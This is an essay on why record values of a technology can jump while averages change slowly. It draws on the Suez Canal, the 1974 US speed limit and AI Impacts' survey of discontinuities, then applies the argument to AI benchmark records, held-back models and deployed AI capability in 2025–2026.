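The Suez Canal opened on 17 November 1869 and shortened the sea route from London to Bombay from about 10,700 nautical miles to 6,300. The shortest available route thus fell by 41 percent in a day. The average distance that ships sailed depended on how many of them used the canal. If $s$ is their share of voyages between the two ports, the average in nautical miles was

$$10{,}700 - 4{,}400\,s$$

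With a tenth of voyages going through the canal, the average would fall by only about 4 percent.

Traffic grew over many years, from 486 ships in 1870 to 1,494 in 1875 and 2,026 in 1880. Sailing ships, which still carried much of the cargo to and from Asia, could hardly use the canal because they needed a tow through it and then often met contrary winds in the Red Sea. Owners had to buy steamships to get the full benefit, so the pace of growth depended largely on how quickly they replaced their ships.

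The canal affected news even less, because the mail already crossed Egypt by land. A direct telegraph line to India, opened months after the canal, could shorten the delay far more.

Closing the canal had a more sudden effect than opening it. Egypt closed it during the war of June 1967, and it stayed closed until June 1975. After the canal opened in 1869, many shipowners kept to the old route because they could not use the new one or did not want to. In 1967 all shipowners lost the canal route in the same week, and every ship between London and Bombay had to go round Africa again.

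### The 55 mph speed limit

In January 1974 President Nixon signed a law that denied federal highway money to any state with a speed limit above 55 mph. The states complied within about two months. On rural Interstates, the country's fastest roads, the average speed fell from as much as 65 mph in 1973 to 57 in 1974. Traffic on main rural roads had sped up by about half a mile per hour a year since 1950, so a drop of 8 mph in one year reversed roughly sixteen years of increases.

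The law was only part of the cause, because an embargo begun by Arab oil producers in October 1973 had also made petrol scarce. *First-Year Effects of the Energy Crisis on Traffic in Kentucky (Rural Highways)* (Agent, Herd and Rizenbergs, 1975) reports that fuel-saving measures reduced both travel and speeds. Kentucky didn't post the new limit until 1 March 1974, so comparing 1973 with 1974 combines the effects of the law and the shortage.

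The average also stayed above the limit, and by 1983 it had risen to 59 mph. A government can change the signs on every road in a few weeks, but each driver still chooses a speed, and police can stop only some speeders. Even so, the average fell far more in one year than it could have if drivers had changed their habits independently.

### How many decisions a metric depends on

These cases suggest that whether a measure can jump depends more on how many independent decisions it takes to move it than on whether it is a record or an average. Most averages move only when many separate owners act, but an average can jump if one decision changes most of what it covers.

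Suppose a better machine becomes available, and each owner has a 10 percent chance per year of switching to it. The table compares a fleet with one owner to a fleet divided equally among 100 independent owners.

| | One owner | 100 independent owners |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the fleet that switches in a year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the record rises in the first year | 10% | 99.997% |
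| Chance that at least 30% of the fleet switches in the first year | 10% | about 1 in 40 million |

On average, the fleet with 100 owners and the fleet with one owner change equally fast. With 100 owners, somebody almost certainly sets a new record in the first year, while a jump in the average is nearly impossible. When one owner decides for the whole fleet, the record and the average can only rise together. The distinction between records and typical practice therefore matters most when many people decide separately.

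The number of owners alone can be a poor guide, because separate owners don't always decide independently. The slave traders all had the same strong reason to copper their ships, and American drivers all faced the same fuel shortage and the same law.

The refined claim also covers only what is possible, not what is likely. The Dutch East India Company could have coppered its ships much earlier, and the Post Office's packets were no faster after they had copper. Historians remember the 1866 cable and the 1974 speed limit partly because they had quick effects, so these cases can't show how often averages jump.

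## What a survey of 38 technology trends shows

Testing whether records jump more often than averages requires a large collection of trends. The closest thing to one is AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends in 21 fields, from ship sizes to syphilis deaths. The group found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more (jumps, for short) and traced them to 63 events. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump.

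AI Impacts began the survey with about ninety suggestions, gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward for good examples, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could easily find data. They weren't trying to draw a representative sample, and they treat their counts as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

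### Which metrics jumped

The researchers sorted the metrics by subject and by purpose. The subject categories are *technical* for basic physical quantities, *product* for usable objects or services, *industry* for whole industries, and *societal* for society at large. The purpose categories are *feature*, *performance proxy* and *value proxy*, which differ in how closely the metric reflects the goal of the activity. Most metrics fell into just three of the possible combinations.

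| Category | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other combinations | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

The 22 trends that weren't product features averaged 0.7 jumps each. Product features scored higher, as one would expect if jumps come from single decisions. Typical product features are the span of a bridge and the height of a tower, which one sponsor can increase by building one object.

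Counting related trends separately exaggerates the difference. Four series on the heights of structures and four on the sizes of ships account for 46 of the 73 jumps. The Eiffel Tower counts three times, because it was the tallest structure ever, the tallest freestanding structure ever and the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. Without these eight series, product features still average 3.4 jumps.

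The larger problem is that these categories don't separate records from typical practice. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) is a technical feature, but it is also a record, like the height of the tallest tower.

### Sorting the trends again

The table below sorts the same trends by whether the value depends on a single best instance or on many instances. The list of 18 trends without a jump is reconstructed from AI Impacts' case studies.

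| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 29 | 19 | 83 |
| Typical practice | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Doubtful | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The four clear cases of typical practice are total book production in Western Europe, the price of books in England, and US deaths from and cases of syphilis. The five doubtful ones are:

- the cost of ginning a given value of cotton, and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, which could mean the cheapest method or what users usually paid
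- the effectiveness of syphilis treatment, and its cost including side effects, which could describe the best treatment or the one most patients got
- bandwidth across the Atlantic, which AI Impacts describes in one place as a total and in another as the performance of cables in use

The height of the tallest freestanding structure in existence is also hard to classify, because it can decrease when a tower burns down. It counts as a record here because a single building sets it.

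About two thirds of the records jumped, compared with one of the nine other trends. If the labels were assigned at random, a group of nine would contain at most one trend with a jump only about once in 175 tries. But five of the nine are hard to classify. If they are really records, only four trends describe typical practice, and a random group of four would contain at most one trend with a jump about one time in four. The strength of the result therefore depends almost entirely on how those five trends are classified.

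Some of the trends were also hard to measure. Grace mentions seven with so little data that the researchers could mostly judge only a single development, and none of the seven showed a jump. Neither did the three value proxies, which include the price of books, but Grace warns that the researchers were more likely to miss jumps in those.

The typical price of a book may well have dropped abruptly after printing arrived without adding to the survey's count. Prices fell steeply, but the English data before 1450 rest on just 32 price quotes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* explains that the fall looks like a discontinuity compared with prices after paper replaced parchment, but not clearly so if the trend includes the earlier fall that paper may have caused.

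### The exception

Total book production is the only trend in the rarer categories with any jumps. AI Impacts gives it as an example of an industry metric, and its five jumps match the total for that category. They were 161 years in the year 900, 134 in 1200, 23 in 1300, 180 in 1500 and 138 in 1550.

However, the series has one reading per century until 1500 and one every fifty years afterwards. Production rose from about 2.7 million books in the fourteenth century to 17.6 million in the fifteenth. Before printing, output had doubled every 104 years, so this rise equalled about 280 years of growth at the earlier rate. If output had grown by the same percentage every year, each year would have put it less than two years further ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts cautions that we can infer little about annual production from these jumps.

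That doesn't prove annual production was smooth. At the old growth rate, a rise of about 8 percent in one year would have counted as a ten-year discontinuity. Production could easily have risen that much in one of the early years of printing, so the survey can't establish whether its one exception is real.

### How the selection could mislead

People may also notice jumps in records more readily than jumps in averages. Someone who knows that the Burj Khalifa beat the previous tallest building by more than 300 metres may suggest that a researcher look at building heights. Far fewer people would notice a jump in the average height of buildings. Several of the metrics of typical practice seem to be in the survey only because a famous invention, such as the cotton gin or penicillin, might have affected them.

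Suppose there are 100 records and 100 averages in the world, and 20 of each contain a jump. If people suggest 15 of the records that jumped and 5 that didn't, 75 percent of the records in the survey will have a jump. If they suggest 2 of the averages that jumped and 5 that didn't, only 29 percent of the averages will. Records would then look far more prone to jumps even though jumps are equally common in both.

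Comparing metrics within one field avoids some of this bias. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to get the same explosive effect. Whitney's cotton gin also raised the record for output more clearly than it lowered the cost of ginning. In telecommunications, AI Impacts found no jump in either the performance of the best systems or transatlantic bandwidth.

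Two of these three comparisons fit the idea that records jump more readily. But in both, the record measures performance while the figure closer to typical practice measures cost, and the cost data are poor.

### Records that stayed smooth

Ten of the 29 records had no jump, so being a record does not guarantee one. Some of the ten are weak examples. ImageNet, an image-labelling contest, had only two years of earlier error rates when the AI program AlexNet won in 2012, and the land speed record has jumps on some trend lines but not others.

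Chess is a better example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best program's rating on a Swedish list had no jump between 1984 and 2018, though a step equal to four years of progress stood out in 2008, partly due to faster computers. On another list, reproduced in rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, the best program gained an average of 39 points a year from 2006 to 2021 and never more than 87. A ten-year discontinuity in a single year would have required a gain of about 430 points, enough to score 92 percent against the previous best program.

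The Swedish list's rules make its trend smoother, though. It ranks programs by thousands of games on standard hardware, which excludes purpose-built machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, while the list's best program passed the highest human rating only in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. One match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the better player overall, but a list that included such machines might have jumped in the 1990s.

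The lack of jumps in particle accelerator performance is more surprising, because a single laboratory can set the record by building one machine. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) reports no jump in particle energy, collision energy or the Lorentz factor, which rises as particles approach the speed of light. All three measures come from one chart, so they are closer to one smooth trend than to three separate ones.

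The bandwidth-distance product is the amount of data a link carries per second multiplied by the distance the signal travels. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) treats its growth from 1840 to 2015 as double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Measured against an ordinary exponential trend, optical fibre would be a 27-year jump.

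But that figure depends on a series that leaves out minor improvements. The best copper system of 1975 carried 274 megabits per second over about 1 km between amplifiers, so the product of its speed and distance was about 274. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits per second over up to 10 km, for a product of at most 450. The increase equals less than five years of progress at the growth rate of the time, 11 percent a year. The transition from copper to fibre was probably smooth, although AI Impacts added a note in 2023 that its page contains uncorrected errors.

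One thing that may help keep such records smooth is fast earlier growth. If a metric grows by a fraction $g$ each year, a ten-year discontinuity between two yearly readings requires it to multiply by

$$(1+g)^{11}$$

That means the metric has to grow by 12 percent when $g$ is 1 percent, more than triple when $g$ is 11 percent, and grow fortyfold when $g$ is 40 percent.

As with the airspeed record, competition in these fields leaves few easy improvements unmade. Chess programmers want higher ratings, physicists want more energetic collisions, and telephone companies want to send more data over longer distances.

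### Other explanations

Jumps might be common on metrics that matter little, whether or not they are records. AI Impacts judged in an earlier analysis, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, that jumps of more than ten years were rare on "natural and desirable metrics".

The survey supports this to some extent. Its counts add up only if the two performance proxies with a jump are the airspeed record and the record for cotton ginned per person per day. Each had a single moderate jump, while product features, most of which are also records, averaged 4.6. The difference between records and averages can't explain that gap. But the power of explosives mattered a great deal to armies, and it still jumped by thousands of years' worth of progress.

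The survey's important metrics are often prices or totals, and its unimportant ones are nearly all records, so either importance or record status could explain much of the data. To separate the two, a researcher would need averages that few people care about, such as the average height of factory chimneys, and the survey has no obvious example.

Another possibility is that narrow metrics jump more, because ups and downs in many narrow trends cancel out in a broad one. Grace expects the top speed of one maker's cars to be jumpier than that of all cars, but also notes that a broad record can jump when a new technology overtakes an old one, as when aircraft overtook ships on the Atlantic. Four of the survey's ten events with large, robust jumps come from transatlantic speed, a broad metric, so narrowness doesn't look like the main cause.

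Weak competition helps explain why one sponsor finds so much room for improvement. Grace lists its effect as an open question, and high-temperature superconductors are a difficult case for the idea. A discovery in 1986 set off a rush of research on similar materials, and the following year the record rose from 35 to 93 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Even when competitors have used up the known opportunities, a record can still jump if researchers find a new class of materials.

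### A fair test

A better study would draw technologies at random from a list compiled for another purpose. For each one, researchers would collect a record and an average of the same quantity, in the same units and at the same intervals. They would set the rule for drawing trends before looking at the results, and note how many owners control the average.

Only pairs in which one series jumps and the other doesn't would help decide the question. Among ten such pairs, the record might be the one that jumped in nine. If both kinds of series were equally likely to jump, the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be about 2 percent. If one pair in five were informative, the study would need about fifty technologies to find ten. The airspeed record and the average speed of airliners make one suitable pair, but it wasn't chosen at random.

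The closest attempt at a random sample is Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), which takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and so removes much of the bias towards famous jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't, and called 12 of the discontinuities big. But Sempere judged whole technologies, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, so the results can't show whether a record or an average moved.

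*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the costs of 53 technologies as a steady percentage fall plus random shocks that partly carry over from year to year. In a simplified version, suppose the shocks are independent and normally distributed, with a typical size of 10 percent. If costs usually fall by 10 percent a year, a ten-year discontinuity requires a shock ten times the typical size, which should almost never happen. If costs usually fall by 1 percent a year, a typical shock is enough, and a jump would occur one year in six. A fair test should therefore also compare each jump with the usual noise in its series.

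Epoch AI's recent *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checks four measures of the best AI models' abilities for changes in pace as well as single jumps, and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, show both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as fast. Grace found a similar pattern in older technologies, where 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change of pace had a jump at the same time. Epoch AI's test has no matching series for the AI that people typically use.

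## What an AI benchmark record measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The *benchmark record* is the highest score any AI system has reached on it, whatever the attempt cost and whether or not the public can use the system. If $S(m, e, k, t)$ is the score of model $m$ at effort setting $e$, with $k$ attempts per question and tools $t$, the record is

$$R = \max_{m,\,e,\,k,\,t} S(m, e, k, t)$$

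Most people use only a few of these combinations, usually cheap ones with a single attempt. A company can therefore raise the record by improving a combination that hardly anyone uses.

### Effort, tools, attempts and tuning

Reasoning models usually score higher when they do more computation before answering. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which does more computation per question. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale for many benchmarks, Pro scores 161.7 and the standard version 158.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick replies released in May, scores 143.6. The record on this index rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, so the 18-point gap between Pro and Instant equals almost sixteen months of progress at that rate. Five of the thirteen models that set the record between September 2024 and June 2026 were Pro versions.

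Tools can matter even more. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported that Grok 4 correctly answered 25.4 percent of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many fields, without tools, and 38.6 percent when it could search the web and run code. Grok 4 Heavy, in which several copies of the model work on the same question and compare their answers, reached 44.4 percent. Heavy cost $300 a month, ten times the price of the ordinary subscription.

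Repeated attempts help most when a wrong answer is easy to spot. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 5 percent of succeeding, fifty independent attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can then pick out a proof that works, but someone who asks for legal advice fifty times has no such program to pick out a good answer.

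Developers can also tune a model to the test. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversational version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranked second, but the public version later ranked 32nd. Epoch AI warns that its index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks.

### Held-back models as prototypes

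In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. It did not release the related Mythos 5 to the public. Anthropic took the same approach in November, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026). Every paying customer could use Fable 5.2, but only vetted groups could use Mythos 5.2, which lacks the same safeguards.

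The safeguards complicate the scores because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in place of Fable 5 when a request triggered them. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the service customers got, including refusals and substitutions. They couldn't test Mythos 5 independently. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, 53 percent, with refusals or substitutions in 9 percent of tasks.

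A held-back model is like the Fairey Delta 2, which broke the airspeed record but was never on sale. Anthropic's figures from spring 2026 show how different the record and the product can be. On the company's own version of the Epoch index, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which was not generally available, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, which customers could use from April, scored only 1 point above the trend, within the usual error.

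Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests several explanations for the Mythos result. It may have been chance, Anthropic may have been catching up after lagging on the index, or the company may have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount. Such an increase would bring some progress early, but the company couldn't keep repeating it. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If the last explanation is right, Anthropic resembles the sponsor who gets a jump in a record by paying a price that ordinary customers wouldn't.

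The comparison with aircraft fails in one respect. Fairey would have needed a factory to turn its prototype into a fleet, but a software company can offer a finished model to everyone as soon as it has enough computers and accepts the risk. Anthropic was selling a Mythos-class model by June.

Outsiders often can't tell how far internal models are ahead of released ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, had unusual access to Anthropic when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

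### Many tests, one system

The Epoch Capabilities Index looks like a measure of typical performance because it draws on many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

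A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15, a model with a capability of 130 would score about 1 percent, one at 160 would score 50 percent, and one at 174 would score 89 percent. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index value.

Using many tests reduces the effect of luck and tuning on any one of them. But the record on the index is still the score of a single model, often run at an expensive setting, just as the decathlon world record is one athlete's total over ten events.

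In Epoch AI's data, the ten models from July and August 2025 average 143.0 points, and the seventeen from the same months of 2026 average 155.1. This rise of 12.0 points is almost the same as the record's rise of 12.5 between the ends of those two summers. The average new model in 2026 was thus about six months behind the record but was improving about as fast. This average is like the one for new vehicles rather than the one for the whole fleet, because it gives a model that few people use the same weight as one that millions use.

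Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in, so its estimate of a record can fall, even though a worse result can't lower an actual record. In its earlier data, which end in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points and GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" effort setting, had 152.0. By September 2026 the estimates were 153.1 and 153.3, which put GPT-5.2 ahead.

### How large was the jump in November 2026?

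*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the gain equals

$$\frac{174 - 169}{14} \approx 0.36 \text{ years, or } 4.3 \text{ months}$$

GPT-6 Astra isn't in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September, so its record was probably no more than ten weeks old when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Subtracting that time leaves a discontinuity of two to four months.

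Treating the autumn's progress as one step avoids the uncertain date. Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. Five months later the record was 174, a gain equal to almost ten months of progress at the trend rate, which put the record about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a record of about 168 for early November, with a 90 percent range of roughly 164 to 174, so the result was unusual but not extraordinary.

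The choice of trend changes the answer a great deal. The table assumes that GPT-6 Astra's record was between zero and ten weeks old.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Value of the 5-point gain | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 10 months | 8 to 10 months |
| From GPT-4 in 2023 to Fable 5 in 2026 | 11 | 5 months | 3 to 5 months |
| Reasoning models from September 2024 | 14 | 4 months | 2 to 4 months |
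| Anthropic's internal index | 29 | 2 months | 0 to 2 months |

The third row is the best choice for the public record, because the pace clearly changed when reasoning models arrived. The last row comes from a METR chart that includes unreleased models, and it assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is the same size as one on Epoch AI's. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws that chart with different selections of models. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well.

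The result also depends on the scale. Stretching only the upper part of the scale would change the result, but multiplying every score by ten would not, because the gain and the yearly rate would both grow tenfold. METR's *time horizon*, for example, is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, so the same gain in points meant a larger gain in hours higher up the scale.

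If that relation still holds, 14 points a year means a sevenfold increase. On an exponential trend, a doubling again corresponds to about four months of progress. On a straight line through the previous year's growth in hours, it would correspond to fourteen months. The exponential trend makes more sense here because the series curves upwards so strongly.

The scores themselves also contain error. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Fable 5 is about three points either way. If the two newest scores have similar and independent errors, the true gain could be anywhere from half a point to nine and a half points, which is equivalent to two weeks to eight months of progress.

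An AI release would have to gain at least 140 points on this index to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, and no plausible release could do that. The weakest model in Epoch AI's data, a small one from April 2023, scores 54, only 120 points below Fable 5.2. Ten years is too coarse a unit for measuring sudden changes in a field that moves this fast.

### A change of slope in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, its average loss over $N$ pieces is

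$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss, for which lower is better, for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two line segments to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

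This is a change of slope, which can happen without a jump. After $t$ years at the new pace, the loss has fallen as far as it would have in $7.1t$ years at the old one, so it is $6.1t$ years ahead of the old trend. After one month, it is about six months ahead. But a researcher whose readings were twenty months apart would find a ten-year discontinuity, just as widely spaced data can make the gradual replacement of a fleet look sudden.

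One possible explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If catching up is the main cause, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two reasons to doubt the measurement: the sample of code was small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, between some models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, but Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

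Effort settings, tools and repeated attempts don't affect loss, so it avoids some of the problems with benchmark records. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. For this reason, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) considers loss an incomplete basis for limits on AI development.

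The two measures have often moved separately. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their score on the Epoch index rose by 27 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, largely because of reinforcement learning.

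In 2026 the loss broke its trend, but the Epoch index did not. To explain the gap, three METR researchers suggest, so far only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Counting solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

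Such a count adds up many firsts. A proved theorem stays proved, so the total can only rise, and one success by one system is enough to raise it. On 20 November, for instance, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models that the public couldn't use. But each success adds only one, so a single lucky result can't move the count far, which makes the count better evidence of broad ability than any one proof.

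At the average pace of 1992 to 2025, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. If the half-year counts as a single data point, the discontinuity is more than 33 years. If the solutions were spread evenly over the half-year, they would have come about six days apart, and each would equal roughly one year of progress at the old rate.

This count leapt ahead by decades while the Epoch index was only months ahead, likely in part because of a threshold like the one aircraft crossed when they could fly over the Atlantic. A model that completes most of a proof adds nothing to the count. Suppose an open problem has a difficulty of 180 on the index scale and a slope of 0.3. A model at 150 points would have about 1 chance in 8,000 of solving it, one at 165 would have 1 chance in 90, and one at 174 would have 1 in 7. Steady progress from 165 to 174 would take less than eight months and make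 success about thirteen times as likely.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 full or partial solutions to open problems. An unreleased model produced them, almost all from a single AI agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result on roughly 9 percent of them.

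Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000, too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the true cost per result was about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. That may still be cheap for an important theorem. The total of 372 doesn't show the cost or the failure rate. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent.

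Counting results also gives them equal weight, even when they differ in significance. Epoch AI sorts its list of open problems by significance, and its *About FrontierMath* describes the AI results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Mathematical significance is separate from practical value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the October results but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

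### Does rivalry keep the jumps small?

Several companies compete for AI records, and most new records have been small improvements. Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the record on the Epoch index about every seven and a half weeks, by an average of 2.2 points. Some leads were well within the margin of error. When Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

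The largest step came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models to use the new method of reasoning, raised the record by 6.6 points. This put the record more than ten months ahead of its earlier pace of 6 points a year. Competitors hadn't already made this gain because the method was new, as with the superconductors of 1986.

Although several companies were competing, OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records in that period, Google two and Anthropic one. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's faster trend after 2024 was OpenAI's own. Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025, which let it catch up and then take the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, and a change in who holds the record can look like a change in the pace of the whole field.

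On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it, ending its lead. Ordinary ships took four decades to match the length of the *Great Eastern*, but a tie within eight days suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar progress before either released its model.

Rivalry can keep public records smooth only if companies release their best models. Otherwise, the gap between public and internal records can grow unseen until a company publishes. Limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could have a similar effect. Companies would agree not to pass a given level of loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Lorica notes that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. When they met the condition, several months of progress might reach the public record at once.

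## How far a jump in AI records carries over to wide use

The history of ships and aircraft suggests an argument for discounting news of an AI benchmark record:

1. A record can jump when one actor succeeds, but an average moves only when many people change what they use.
2. A benchmark record depends on one system.
3. The quality of the AI that people ordinarily use, or *deployed capability*, is an average.
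4. A jump in a benchmark record is therefore weak evidence about deployed capability.

The argument that records jump more readily than averages works for jet airliners because each airline decided for itself when to replace its aircraft. It works less well for AI because a few companies run the most popular models on their own computers and can replace those models in a day. But customers still decide what to pay for, and employers decide which jobs to hand over to AI.

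Let $w_i$ be the share of all requests that go to model $i$, and $C_i$ the model's capability. Deployed capability is then

$$D = \sum_i w_i C_i$$

Suppose a company that handles 60 percent of all requests gives every user a model that is 10 points better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. $D$ then rises by 6 points, which is about five months of progress at the record's recent pace of 14 points a year. If the better model answers only 7 percent of the company's requests, $D$ rises by 0.42 points, or about eleven days of progress.

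Deployed capability is one of several things people might want to know about AI. The table matches common questions to metrics and shows who has to act before each metric can change.

| Question | Metric | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Can any AI do this at all? | Benchmark record, including unreleased models | One company |
| What can a customer buy? | Best model on sale, and its price | One company with enough computers |
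| How good is the AI that people use? | Deployed capability | A few companies, and the users who choose plans and settings |
| What does a known ability cost? | Lowest price for a fixed score | One seller |
| Can people run it without the provider? | Lag to models that anyone can download | One developer willing to publish |
| Can it do a job? | Share of real work that a client or employer would accept | One company |
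| Has it changed the economy? | Adoption by firms, output per hour | Many firms |

### When OpenAI changed the default

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users. Most of them had been getting GPT-4o, a model that answers without reasoning first. GPT-5 sent easy requests to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model.

Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen after the change from less than 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 percent to 24 percent among Plus subscribers.

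No airline fleet ever changed that fast. But on a given day 93 percent of free users still didn't use a reasoning model, even though OpenAI had built one and chose which model users got by default. Reasoning takes more computing, and OpenAI tightly limited how much free users could use it.

Most people stayed with the new default. After complaints, OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users, but in January 2026 the company reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the old model's appeal, since free users couldn't choose it.

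The AI capability that people use can also fall while the benchmark record stays the same. In December 2025, according to Wired, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model and made a faster model their default. Free users could still select reasoning themselves, but few had done so before August 2025.

Together, these figures support half of the objection to the original argument. Within days, a provider can change the model that hundreds of millions of people use, much as one cable changed the delay of commercial news in 1866. But the best model is expensive to run, so the provider may not give it to everyone.

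### What people can use, and what they use it for

Customers of a single company can see a jump even when the overall record does not change. Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public two weeks later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Argon scored 166 on the Epoch index, against 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September. A nine-point gain takes almost eight months at the usual pace, but this one took little more than a month. Part of the gap is due to Flash being Google's cheaper line. The overall record stayed at 169, shared by GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

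A new record can also make little difference to ordinary users. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, did not expect it to be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Mowshowitz recommended it for long, complex or difficult tasks.

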